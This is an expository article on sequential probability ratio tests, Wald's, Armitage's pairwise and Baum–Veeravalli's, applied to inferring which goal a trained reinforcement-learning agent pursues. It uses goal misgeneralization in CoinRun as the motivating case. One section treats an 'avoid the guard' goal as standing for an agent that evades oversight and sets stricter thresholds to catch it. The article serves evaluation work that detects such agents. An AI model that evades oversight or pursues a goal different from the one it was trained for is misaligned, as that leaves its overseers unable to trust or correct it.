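# Multi-hypothesis sequential probability ratio tests for telling an AI agent's candidate goals apart

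## Candidate goals as competing predictions of behavior

A multi-hypothesis sequential probability ratio test is a statistical procedure for choosing among several explanations of a stream of data without collecting more data than necessary. After each observation, the tester compares how well each explanation fits all the data so far, and stops once one fits sufficiently better than the others. The version for two explanations goes back to Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It grew out of wartime weapons testing, where a US Navy captain had complained that firing thousands of rounds was wasteful when an experienced officer could see after a few hundred which of two methods was better.

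AI safety researchers face a problem with the same structure when they ask what goal a trained agent is pursuing. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training strengthens the behavior that earns reward. An agent that behaves well in training has learned to earn reward there, but pursuing any of several goals may earn it equally well.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the now-standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent dodged obstacles as skillfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The goals "collect the coin"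 and "reach the end of the level" had predicted the same behavior throughout training, and their predictions differed only on the new levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gave the same result.

More training data of the same kind would not have helped. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines two goals as ambiguous on a set of situations if, in each of them, exactly the same policies (complete rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. If an agent acts optimally in those situations, its behavior fits both goals, no matter how long it is observed. The concern extends well beyond arcade games. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes three families of motivation that training would favor equally: wanting reward or influence for its own sake, wanting something that influence would later bring, and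 a mix of cruder drives that happen to produce the same behavior together.

An evaluator has to watch the agent in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, and decide how long to watch. Experimenters usually decide this in advance. Langosco and colleagues, for instance, tested whether their agent was moving right or moving to the wall at the end of the level by building levels with a wall it could pass through. The agent passed through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Suppose "move right" gives that behavior probability 0.9 and "move to the wall" gives it 0.1. Each passage then multiplies the odds in favor of "move right" by nine. An evaluator who required a factor of 100 could have stopped after three passages, when the factor reaches 729.

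### From a goal to action probabilities

A goal alone does not determine what an agent will do, because agents make mistakes, explore and get stuck. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The evaluator also needs a model of how the agent chooses before a record of its behavior can count as evidence for or against "wants yellow things".

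Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build the prediction in two steps. They first solve the planning problem for each goal, which gives the best action in every state. They then assume that the agent is epsilon-greedy: it takes a best action with probability 1 − epsilon, and shares the remaining epsilon equally among the other actions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses the same rule for predicting what other agents will do. (The main alternative is a softmax rule, under which better actions are smoothly more likely.)

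With three actions, one of them best, and an epsilon of 0.4, the best action gets probability 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.2. Those numbers define a small example. An agent goes through many separate trials and carries no memory from one to the next. In each trial it goes to the coin, goes to the exit or keeps away from a guard, and the evaluator has three candidate goals:

| Candidate goal | Goes to coin | Goes to exit | Avoids guard |
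|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reach the exit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Avoid the guard | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An epsilon of 0.4 is a lot of noise for a competent agent, but it slows the test enough to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Experiments in simple settings give fairly encouraging evidence that real agents choose with such regularity. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek colored shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of shapes, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they fitted one score per shape and modeled the choice probability as a function of the difference between two scores. The scores correctly predicted which shape an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

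### Likelihood, log-likelihood ratio and divergence

The likelihood of a candidate goal is the probability that it assigns to the behavior recorded so far. When trials are independent, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions. Suppose the agent goes to the coin in the first two trials, avoids the guard in the third, goes to the exit in the fourth, and goes to the coin in the fifth. "Collect the coin" has likelihood 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.00864, and "Reach the exit" has likelihood 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.00096. Both numbers are tiny because any particular long record is improbable, but only their ratio matters, and the first is nine times the second.

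The logarithm of that quotient is the log-likelihood ratio of coin over exit, which is easier to work with because it adds up over trials. Each trip to the coin adds ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 = 1.099 to it, and each trip to the exit subtracts the same amount. Avoiding the guard adds nothing, since both goals give that action probability 0.2. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore ln 3 times the coin's lead, which is the number of trips to the coin minus the number of trips to the exit. After the five trials above, the lead is 2, so the log-likelihood ratio is 2 ln 3 = ln 9.

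How fast should the lead grow if the agent really does want the coin? The answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(i||j), the average log-likelihood ratio in favor of goal i over goal j gained per observation when i is true:

D(i||j) = sum over actions x of p_i(x) ln [p_i(x) / p_j(x)]

where p_i(x) is the probability that goal i gives to action x. For coin against exit this is

0.6 ln 3 + 0.2 ln(1/3) + 0.2 ln 1 = 0.4 ln 3 = 0.439 nats,

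a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Coin against guard gives the same sum with the last two terms swapped, and by symmetry so do the other pairs, in both directions. That is a convenience of the example. In general D(i||j) and D(j||i) differ, and the divergence is zero only when two goals give every action the same probability, which is the predicament of an evaluator who has nothing but ambiguous training levels to look at.

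The divergence also depends on what the evaluator records. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference plausibly came from better survival, since the standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. If two candidate goals predicted coin rates this close, recording only whether the agent got the coin would yield about 0.0027 nats per level, roughly 1/160 of the amount in the three-action example. Recording whether the agent turned back for a coin it had missed would give far more information about the goal.

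Two quantities measure how good a test is. An error probability is the chance that, when a given goal is true, the test accepts a different one. The evaluator chooses the permitted value, alpha. The expected sample size is the average of T, the random number of observations before the test stops, again when a given goal is true.

### Wald's test for two goals

If we leave the guard aside for now, the agent wants either the coin or the exit. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the evaluator picks a log threshold a and starts a running sum at zero. After each observation, the evaluator adds the new log-likelihood ratio of coin over exit. If the sum reaches a, the evaluator stops and accepts "collect the coin". If it falls to −a, the evaluator stops and accepts "reach the exit". Otherwise, the evaluator takes another observation. The two thresholds may differ in size when one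 mistake is worse than the other.

When the agent's goal is "reach the exit", the test wrongly accepts the coin with probability at most e^(−a). On any record where the test accepts the coin, the coin's likelihood is at least e^a times the exit's, so the record's probability under "reach the exit" is at most e^(−a) times its probability under "collect the coin". Over all such records, the probabilities under "reach the exit" add up to the chance of wrongly accepting the coin, and those under "collect the coin" add up to at most 1, which gives the bound. An evaluator who permits an error probability of alpha can therefore set a = ln(1/alpha), which is 4.605 for alpha = 0.01. The argument does not depend on when the test stops, so the bound still holds if the evaluator checks the record after every observation.

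The expected sample size follows from a result known as Wald's identity: the average value of the sum at stopping equals the expected number of observations times the average gain per observation. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the proof, which turns on one fact. Whether the test is still running when the nth observation arrives depends only on the earlier ones, so the nth gain still averages D(i||j). When errors are rare the sum nearly always stops close to a on the correct side, and so

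E_i[T] ≈ a / D(i||j),

the threshold over the divergence. In the example that is 4.605 / 0.439, or about 10.5 observations.

The approximation can be checked here because each observation multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, 1 or 1/3, and the lecture notes solve this kind of case exactly. If the evaluator stops when one action leads the other by k, the error probability is 1/(3^k + 1) and the expected sample size is 2.5k × (1 − 2/(3^k + 1)).

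| Lead required | Likelihood ratio at stopping | Error probability | Expected sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6% | 7.0 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.2% | 9.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.4% | 12.4 |

A lead of 4 just misses the one-percent target, so the evaluator needs a lead of 5 and waits 12.4 observations on average instead of 10.5. The difference is almost entirely due to overshoot. The sum has to pass 4.605 but can only stop at 5 ln 3 = 5.493, and the extra 0.89 nats takes about two observations at 0.439 nats each. Overshoot matters less as the threshold rises because, as Lehmann (2012) points out in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, it comes from the last observation alone and does not accumulate.

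The SPRT can need far fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test. Lehmann gives the example of deciding whether a success rate is 5% or 17%, with permitted error probabilities of 5% and 10%. A fixed-length test needs 57 observations, while the SPRT needs an average of 31.4 if the rate is 5% and 30.0 if it is 17%.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that an SPRT has the smallest expected sample size under each of its two hypotheses among all tests of those hypotheses whose error probabilities are no larger than its own. Such a test therefore cannot finish sooner on average than the SPRT when the agent wants the coin, even by taking longer when the agent wants the exit.

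Lehmann's version of the proof shows where the two thresholds come from. He assigns a loss to each observation and to each kind of mistake, and starts with some prior probability that the agent wants the coin. Past observations can't be undone, so the next decision depends only on the current probability of "collect the coin". Another observation is worthwhile only if that probability is not too close to 0 or 1, so the rule with the smallest expected total loss is to keep watching while the probability stays inside a certain interval. Since the probability rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, the ends of the interval correspond to two thresholds on the ratio, which makes the rule an SPRT. Lehmann then shows that for any SPRT and any prior, some choice of losses makes that SPRT the best rule. A rival test with no larger error probabilities has no larger expected loss from mistakes, so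 it cannot use fewer observations on average, where the average weights the two goals by the prior. Because this holds for any prior, letting the prior probability of the coin approach 1, and then 0, shows that the rival cannot use fewer observations on average under either goal.

### Three standing assumptions

All of this assumes that the true goal is on the evaluator's list, that the evaluator knows the probability of each action under that goal, and that the observations are independent. The theory for longer lists of goals starts from the same assumptions.

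Whether observations are independent depends partly on what the evaluator counts as one observation. Suppose an agent picks a target at the start of an episode and then walks ten steps toward it. An evaluator who counts the steps as ten independent choices multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 ten times, to 59,049, even though the agent made only one decision. Treating the whole episode as one observation avoids this. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the error bounds still hold for dependent observations if the evaluator computes the likelihood ratio from the correct joint probabilities, but the formulas for expected sample size do not.

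The action probabilities are harder to know. Suppose the agent in the example wants the coin but makes more errors than the evaluator believes, taking the three actions with probabilities 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. Waiting for a lead of 5 then gives the wrong answer 7.9% of the time, rather than the 0.4% the evaluator expects. Orseau and colleagues handle an unknown epsilon by averaging the likelihood over every value from 0 to 1, which helps if the errors are spread evenly over the other actions.

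An agent's mistakes may not be evenly spread noise. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grids to a goal square, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, yet 75% of its non-optimal moves took it toward the useless key. Evenly spread noise is unlikely to produce that pattern. Arghal and colleagues also warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a different goal, so a wrong assumption about an agent's competence can be mistaken for evidence about its goals.

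The assumption that the list contains the true goal is the most demanding of the three. Redwood Research describes its three families of motivation as central but not exhaustive. If the agent in the example wants to avoid the guard, but the evaluator tests only coin against exit with a required lead of 5, trips to the coin and to the exit each have probability 0.2. The lead then tends toward neither goal. The test takes 62.5 observations on average, five times as long as it should, and accepts the coin or the exit with equal probability. Both answers are wrong, yet the evidence at stopping looks as decisive as it would for a true goal. In a milder case from Lehmann, a test of success rates 0.4 and 0.6 with error probabilities of 0.005 takes 170 observations on average when the true rate is 0.5, while a fixed-sample test needs only 160.

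### Adding the third goal

The obvious remedy is to add "avoid the guard" to the list, but the SPRT then no longer applies without modification. With two goals, two thresholds are enough because a single number, the lead of coin over exit, contains all the evidence in the record for choosing between them. With three goals, there are two separate leads to track, coin over exit and coin over guard, and subtracting the first from the second gives the lead of exit over guard. The two leads together define a point in a plane, so a pair of thresholds on a single line cannot define when to stop.

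The evaluator also can't trust the old test if it is run on only one pair of goals. Suppose that after 16 trials the agent has gone to the coin six times, gone to the exit once and avoided the guard nine times. The coin leads the exit by 5, so the test of that pair stops and accepts the coin. But "avoid the guard" leads the coin by 3, so its likelihood is 27 times as high as the coin's.

The optimality proof also breaks down when there are more than two goals. With two goals, the evaluator's beliefs lie on a line, and the beliefs that justify another observation form an interval defined by its two endpoints. With three goals, two probabilities are free, so the possible beliefs fill a triangle. The region that justifies another observation is then bounded by curves, which are far harder to find than two numbers. In *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Bartroff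 and Tartakovsky (2024) call the search for a test that minimizes expected sample size under every hypothesis at once "daunting". They write that a significant part of the twentieth-century work on the problem instead explored ways of combining one-sided versions of Wald's test, and the earliest example they cite is Peter Armitage's from 1950.

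## Armitage's pairwise test

Sobel and Wald published a test for three hypotheses in 1949, before Armitage's. It applies to a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. Two dividing points split the possible means into three intervals, and the test decides which one contains the true mean. It runs two SPRTs on the same data, one to decide whether the mean is below or above the lower dividing point and the other to do the same for the upper point. Around each point is a zone of indifference, where either neighboring interval counts as a right answer.

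De Boer, in *Sequential Test with Three Possible Decisions for Testing an Unknown Probability*, adapted the method to the success rate of a yes-or-no experiment. One SPRT tests whether the rate is below or above a lower point, and a second does the same for an upper point. "Below" from both tests means the lowest interval, "above" from both means the highest, and "above the lower point, below the upper point" means the middle. The fourth combination, below the lower point and above the upper one, is contradictory. It can occur because the two tests stop at different times, after different amounts of data. De Boer rules it out by restricting the boundaries so that the record cannot reach "below the lower point" before it has passed "below the upper point".

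In one of de Boer's examples, with zones of indifference from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8 and an error rate of 5%, a fixed-length test needs 55 observations. The double test needs fewer on average, except when the true rate is near 0.25 or 0.75, inside one of the zones. Capping the double test at 25 observations raises the error rate to 15%, so evaluators with a small fixed budget of episodes risk more errors.

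Peter Armitage's 1950 paper ran an SPRT on every pair of hypotheses, so the hypotheses didn't need an order. This suits goals such as "collect the coin", "reach the exit" and "avoid the guard", which have no order. When hypotheses can be ordered, as success rates and normal means can, a tester can compare only neighbors. Armitage recalls in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* that he had by then left the National Physical Laboratory for a post in medical statistics, but kept an interest in sequential analysis.

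### The stopping rule

With M candidate goals there are M(M−1)/2 pairs. Write λ_ij(n) for the log-likelihood ratio of goal i over goal j after n observations, and let a be the log threshold. The test runs as follows:

1. Start every λ_ij at zero.
2. After each observation x, add ln [p_i(x) / p_j(x)] to λ_ij, for every pair.
3. If some goal i has λ_ij(n) ≥ a against every rival j, stop and accept i. Otherwise take another observation.

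Ten goals make 45 pairs, but the evaluator needs only ten running sums, because each λ_ij is the difference between two log-likelihoods. When all pairs share one threshold, the evaluator need only compare the leading goal with the runner-up.

A pair's ratio keeps changing with each observation even after it passes its threshold a. If it falls back below a before the other pairs have passed their thresholds, the test continues.

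Sources disagree about whom to credit with this rule. Simons, in *A Sequential Three Hypothesis Test for Determining the Mean*, describes Armitage's procedure for three normal means as a graph with six straight lines, two for each pair of means. The tester plots the running total of the observations against their number, and accepts the lowest mean once the point lies below both of the lines that separate it from the other two means. Those two means have similar acceptance regions, and the inequalities in step 3 define exactly these regions. Bartroff and Tartakovsky, however, attribute the rule to a 1977 paper by Lorden and call it the accepting matrix SPRT. Armitage's and Lorden's versions differ in their thresholds. Armitage allowed any constants above 1 as thresholds for the likelihood ratios and controlled the errors with a simple bound. Lorden corrected the thresholds for overshoot and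 proved that the corrected test is nearly optimal.

The test stops with probability 1 if one of the candidate goals is true. When goal i is true, each λ_ij grows by D(i||j) per observation on average, so all M − 1 of them eventually pass the threshold a. Simons reports that Armitage proved a stronger result for normal means, which is that the test stops whatever the true mean is, even if it isn't one of the candidates.

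### The error bound

The two-goal argument for the error bound carries over almost unchanged. Formally it is a change of measure, which means computing a probability under one goal by reweighting probabilities under another. When goal i is true, it bounds the chance of wrongly accepting j:

P_i(accept j) = E_j[e^(−λ_ji(T)); accept j] ≤ e^(−a) P_j(accept j) ≤ e^(−a).

The middle expression is an average over records generated by goal j. Each record on which the test accepts j contributes the factor that converts its probability under j into its probability under i, and every other record contributes zero. The test accepts j only when λ_ji(T) is at least a, so the factor is at most e^(−a).

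There are M − 1 wrong goals to accept, so the total error probability is at most (M − 1)e^(−a). To keep it below alpha, the evaluator sets

a = ln [(M − 1)/alpha].

The argument doesn't depend on the other hypotheses on the list or on how similar the goals are. This makes the bound general, but also often loose. Simons objects that a tester who relies on it will understate the test's accuracy and could probably do as well with fewer observations.

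Part of the slack comes from overshoot, and the rest from the requirement to beat every rival at once. When the test accepts j, one rival has usually only just fallen behind by a, while the others are further back, and for them e^(−λ_ji(T)) is well below e^(−a). *Hypothesis Designs for Three-Hypothesis Test Problems* (Li and Pu, 2010) reports a million simulated runs per setting, with three equally spaced normal means. The test accepted the middle mean at a likelihood ratio of 13.3, for which the bound allows an error of 7.5%. When an outer mean was true, the test wrongly accepted the middle one in 1.86% of runs if neighboring means were 1.61 standard deviations apart, and in 3.61% if they were 0.61 apart. The bound is tighter when the means are closer together because the steps are smaller, which reduces overshoot. The simulations recorded no noticeable rate of confusing the two outer means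 in any of these settings.

Using the same threshold for every pair of hypotheses can thus give very unequal protection against different errors. Novikov (2024), in *A class of sequential multi-hypothesis tests*, reproduces a calculation by Liu, Gao and Li for three hypotheses about a trend, with every log threshold at 4.6. There are six possible errors, each consisting of accepting one hypothesis when another is true. The bound on each is 1%, but the actual probabilities range from 0.44% to about one in ninety billion.

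### The three-goal example

For the agent that may want to get the coin, reach the exit or avoid the guard, with alpha = 0.01, the formula gives a = ln 200 = 5.298, so the likelihood ratio must reach 200. A lead of four counts gives a ratio of only 81, and a lead of five gives 243. The evaluator therefore stops when one action leads both others by five counts, and the total error probability is at most 2/243, or 0.82%.

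Here is an invented record of such a test:

| Trial | Action | Coin's lead over exit | Coin's lead over guard | Exit's lead over guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exit | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | coin | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | exit | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | coin | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | coin | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | guard | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | coin | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | coin | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | exit | 3 | 5 | 2 |
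| 11 | coin | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | guard | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 13 | exit | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 14 | coin | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 15 | coin | 5 | 7 | 2 |

By trial 9 the likelihood ratio of "collect the coin" to "avoid the guard" has passed the threshold, but "collect the coin" is still only 81 times as likely as "reach the exit". The agent then goes to the exit twice in the next four trials, so the evaluator has to wait until trial 15 to accept "collect the coin". By then it is 243 times as likely as "reach the exit" and 2,187 times as likely as "avoid the guard".

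When the agent wants the coin, this test takes about 15 trials on average, compared with 12.4 for the two-goal test with the same required lead. The third goal lengthens the test because the evaluator must wait until the coin has the required lead over whichever rival is doing better. The longer wait lowers the error probability below its bound, to roughly 0.5%. A required lead of four would still be too small, since the error probability would be roughly 1.6%.

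### Unequal thresholds

If "avoid the guard" describes an agent that evades oversight, an evaluator will worry far more about mistaking such an agent for a harmless coin collector than about the reverse. The pairwise test can account for this by replacing the single threshold with a matrix of thresholds a_ij and accepting goal i once λ_ij ≥ a_ij for every rival j. The same proof shows that the probability of accepting i when j is true is at most e^(−a_ij), so each threshold limits one specific error.

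Suppose the evaluator allows a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each way of missing a guard avoider and 1 in 100 for every other confusion. The required leads are then:

| Goal to accept | Lead over coin | Lead over exit | Lead over guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | – | 5 | 9 |
| Reach the exit | 5 | – | 9 |
| Avoid the guard | 5 | 5 | – |

The lead of nine corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19,683, so the probability that the test assigns a different goal to an agent that wants to avoid the guard is at most 2/19,683, about 0.01%. In the invented record, the test would not stop at trial 15, because the coin leads the guard by only seven.

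Almost all of the extra time is spent testing harmless agents. If the agent wants the coin, that goal's lead over avoiding the guard grows by 0.4 per trial, and reaching nine takes over 22 trials on average instead of about 15. If the agent wants to avoid the guard, the test still needs only two leads of five and takes about as long as before. An evaluator who expects most agents to be harmless should consider this extra time before setting a very strict threshold.

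### Alternatives that fail

It would be simpler to run a separate SPRT on each pair of goals, record each verdict as it comes in and pick the goal that wins all its tests, but there may be no such goal. Suppose a lead of five trials decides a test, and an agent starts with five trips to the coin and three trials avoiding the guard, in mixed order. The coin then leads the exit by five and wins that test. The agent next makes eight trips to the exit, which puts the exit five ahead of the guard and decides that test for the exit. It then avoids the guard in seven straight trials, which puts the guard five ahead of the coin and decides the last test for the guard. After these 23 trials, each goal has won one test and lost one, so the evaluator has no overall winner to pick.

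A closed test ignores later evidence. The pairwise test uses the whole record for every pair, and on this record it would continue because "avoid the guard" is ahead, but leads the exit by only two counts. Sobel and Wald's double test avoids contradictions by restricting its boundaries, but it keeps the first verdict fixed while it waits for the second. Simons points out that the test's decision therefore depends on more than the number of observations and their total, which together contain all the sample's information about a normal mean.

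The double test is modestly slower than Armitage's. Simons compared a version of it with a test of Armitage's form, using candidate means of −1, 0 and 1 and 10,000 simulated experiments for each true mean. The two tests were almost equally accurate. When the true mean was 0, the double test took 13.2 observations on average and the Armitage-type test took 12.5. When the true mean was halfway between two candidates, the averages were 23.7 and 22.2, and at −1 both were 10.4.

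Another extension of the SPRT does much worse. With two goals, the SPRT stops when the more likely goal leads the less likely one by a. For a longer list, this extension stops when the most likely goal leads the *least* likely one by a, and accepts the most likely goal. After six trips to the coin, five to the exit and one trial avoiding the guard, it accepts the coin because the coin leads the guard by five, although the coin is only three times as likely as the exit.

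Raising the threshold corrects the error rate, but the test then takes much longer, and this delay persists as errors become rare. When the agent wants the coin, this rule is most likely to go wrong when the exit's count keeps level with the coin's while the guard's falls behind. The action frequencies in such a run are about 0.4375, 0.4375 and 0.125. The probability that a coin-seeking agent produces these frequencies falls by a factor of e^(0.1455) with each observation, where 0.1455 is the divergence of those frequencies from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The guard's count falls behind by 0.3125 per observation, so each extra count of required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of e^(0.1455/0.3125), about 1.6, compared with 3 for the pairwise test. To match the pairwise test at very small error rates, the evaluator needs a lead about 2.4 times as large and so about 2.4 times as many observations.

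Maximum likelihood works well if the evaluator compares the leading hypothesis with the best-fitting of its rivals. A generalized likelihood ratio makes this comparison, and so does the pairwise test when its thresholds are equal. *Multihypothesis sequential probability ratio tests* (Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 1999) studies two tests, one that corresponds to a generalized likelihood ratio test and one that comes from Bayesian arguments.

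### How far the test is from the optimum

For small problems, a computer can calculate how much an evaluator loses by using this simple rule instead of the best possible one. Novikov (2023), in *A Numerical Approach to Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing for Bernoulli Model*, did this for three hypotheses, that the success rate is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. The method assigns a penalty to each kind of error and sets a maximum number of observations. It finds the best verdict for every possible record at the last step, then works backward, comparing the loss from stopping at each earlier step with the expected loss from continuing. The calculation is manageable because the number of successes so far summarizes the whole record. Novikov then adjusted the penalties until the error probabilities reached a chosen target, and tuned the thresholds of a pairwise test to the same target.

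For an error probability of 1% under each hypothesis, the expected sample sizes were:

| True success rate | Pairwise test, threshold 200 throughout | Pairwise test, tuned thresholds | Computed optimal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 247.4 | 240.1 | 242.0 |
| 0.4 | 372.4 | 298.3 | 298.3 |
| 0.5 | 262.7 | 255.1 | 253.1 |

The optimal test in the last column minimizes the plain average of the three sample sizes, so a pairwise test may need a smaller sample than the optimal test under one hypothesis and a larger one under another. The two tests' averages stay within about 0.3% of each other at every error level Novikov tried, from 10% down to 0.05%.

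Badly chosen thresholds lengthen the test far more than the pairwise rule does. With a threshold of 200 throughout, the test takes a quarter longer than necessary when the true rate is 0.4. The error bound assumes that every rival hypothesis is equally likely to be accepted by mistake, but an agent with a success rate of 0.3 is almost never mistaken for one with a rate of 0.5. The actual error probabilities were therefore only 0.26% and 0.30% under 0.3 and 0.5, compared with 0.92% under 0.4, which has a close neighbor on each side. The tuned test requires a likelihood ratio of about 183 against the middle hypothesis but only 52 and 62 against the outer ones, so it can accept the middle one much sooner. This tuning would not help in the coin example, where the three goals are equally similar to one another.

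The pairwise test's close match with the optimum depends on weighting all the hypotheses equally. An evaluator who screens many agents, nearly all with the same goal, would rather save time under that goal. Novikov gave the rate of 0.5 a weight of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, and compared tests with identical error probabilities. The weighted average was 105.07 observations for the optimal test and 135.32 for the pairwise test, nearly 29% more. The optimal test needed fewer observations on average when the rate was 0.5 (101.3 instead of 134.3), but many more when the rate was 0.3 (320.1 instead of 139.7).

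These trade-offs are also why Novikov doubts that any test of three or more hypotheses can be the fastest under all of them at once, as the SPRT is for two. Such a test would have to minimize the weighted average for every choice of weights, and different weights seem to require different tests. Novikov offers this as an opinion and has no formal counterexample, because the error probabilities for yes-or-no data change in jumps and are hard to match exactly.

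Novikov's 2024 paper tries less extreme weights, in a setting modeled on a cancer trial with success rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Efficiency here is the optimal test's weighted average divided by the pairwise test's:

| Error probability | Optimal test | Pairwise test | Efficiency of pairwise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.93 | 27.04 | 84.8% |
| 5% | 33.35 | 38.02 | 87.7% |
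| 1% | 54.42 | 58.82 | 92.5% |
| 0.1% | 81.37 | 85.74 | 94.9% |

The gap is a substantial loss at an error probability of 10%. It stays at four or five observations as the evaluator demands more certainty and the tests grow longer, so it matters less.

Most of the pairwise test's loss of efficiency can be avoided without any backward calculation. Novikov proposes a simplified test that keeps the penalties and weights of the optimal one but drops the term for the value of future observations. For each hypothesis, the test adds up the rivals' likelihoods, weighted by the penalties. It stops as soon as the smallest of these sums is no larger than the weighted average of all the likelihoods. In the cancer example, its efficiency is 97.6% at an error probability of 10% and at least 99.3% at the stricter levels. With equal weights on rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, its efficiency never falls below 99.3%.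 On the trend problem of Liu, Gao and Li, by contrast, the pairwise and simplified tests perform almost identically, with 14.34 and 14.36 observations respectively when there is no trend. Novikov also rewrites the simplified rule in terms of the posterior probability of each hypothesis, on which Baum and Veeravalli based their 1994 test.

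## Baum and Veeravalli's posterior test

Carl Baum and Venugopal Veeravalli derived their 1994 test from a Bayesian version of the problem. The evaluator starts with a prior probability for each candidate goal and incurs a loss of c for each observation and a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict. If c = 0.001, for instance, the evaluator would watch up to ten more trials to make a wrong verdict one percentage point less likely. The best test minimizes the probability of a wrong verdict plus c times the expected number of observations, with both averaged over the prior.

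*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treated the general form of this choice, between stopping to take one of several actions and incurring a further loss to get more information. The exact solution is easy to write down but very hard to compute when the list of goals is long. Baum and Veeravalli's test is a simple approximation to it.

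### The value of another observation

The evaluator's current probability that the agent has goal i is q_i, and the smallest expected loss from this point on is V(q). V excludes the loss from observations already made, so it depends only on the current probabilities.

An evaluator who stops now should accept the most probable goal, and is wrong with probability 1 − max_i q_i. An evaluator who continues pays c and sees action x with probability f(x) = Σ_i q_i p_i(x). By Bayes' rule, each q_i then changes to q_i p_i(x)/f(x). If q^x stands for the whole updated list, the best choice satisfies

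V(q) = min { 1 − max_i q_i , c + Σ_x f(x) V(q^x) }.

This is the problem's Bellman equation. V appears on both sides because the value of one more observation depends on what the evaluator would do after it.

Looking one step ahead is not enough, as in the example of the agent that may want to get the coin, reach the exit or avoid the guard. With equal priors, an evaluator who guesses before any trial has a 0.667 chance of error. After one trial, the goal that matches the action has probability 0.6, so the chance of error falls to 0.4.

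Suppose the agent went to the coin. One more trial would not improve the evaluator's 60% chance of being right. If the agent goes to the exit next, "reach the exit" only becomes as probable as "collect the coin", so the evaluator can do no better than accept the coin whatever happens. Two more trials can change the decision, and they raise the chance of being right to 69.6%. An evaluator who looked only one step ahead would therefore stop after a single trial, however small the penalty for each observation. Finding the best time to stop requires working backward from a distant last trial, as Novikov's numerical method does.

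### The triangle of probabilities

With three goals, the probabilities q_1, q_2 and q_3 add up to 1, so they define a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one goal. The probability of a goal is the point's distance from the side opposite its corner, as a fraction of the triangle's height. The test starts at the prior, which is the center if the goals are equally likely, and each observation moves the point. The evaluator should stop and accept a goal when the point enters the region around that goal's corner, and keep observing while the point is in the middle region.

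In *Bayesian Optimal Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing in Exponential Families*, Wang (2015) follows one such path for three normal distributions with means of 45, 55 and 60, a standard deviation of 5 and equal priors. The first observation, 58, nearly rules out 45 and gives 55 and 60 probabilities of 0.466 and 0.515. After the second, 52, the mean of 55 leads with 0.721. The third, 41, raises the probability of 45 from 0.013 to 0.399 and lowers that of 60 to 0.008. The fourth, 57, raises the probability of 55 to 0.949, which is inside its acceptance region for the costs that Wang chose.

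The acceptance regions are convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Wald and Wolfowitz had already used this kind of convexity to prove that the SPRT is optimal, and they built on it in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1950). The expected cost of any complete rule for stopping and deciding is an average of its costs under the separate goals, weighted by their probabilities, so it changes linearly along a segment. V is the smallest of these linear functions, so between two points it is never below the straight line joining its values there. If accepting the coin at once is best at two points, then V equals 1 − q_coin at both. Since 1 − q_coin is linear, V is at least 1 − q_coin between them. It can't be more, because accepting the coin is always available. Accepting the coin is therefore best along the whole segment.

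Each region is convex, but its edge is generally curved. Suppose "collect the coin" has a probability of 0.95. If the remaining 0.05 belongs to a goal that predicts very different actions, a few more trials would probably settle the matter, so the evaluator should continue. If it belongs to a goal that predicts almost the same actions, a few more trials would change nothing, and the evaluator may do better to stop. Wang constructs an example of this kind, with an observation cost of 0.1, and concludes that a boundary based only on the leading hypothesis's probability misses this difference.

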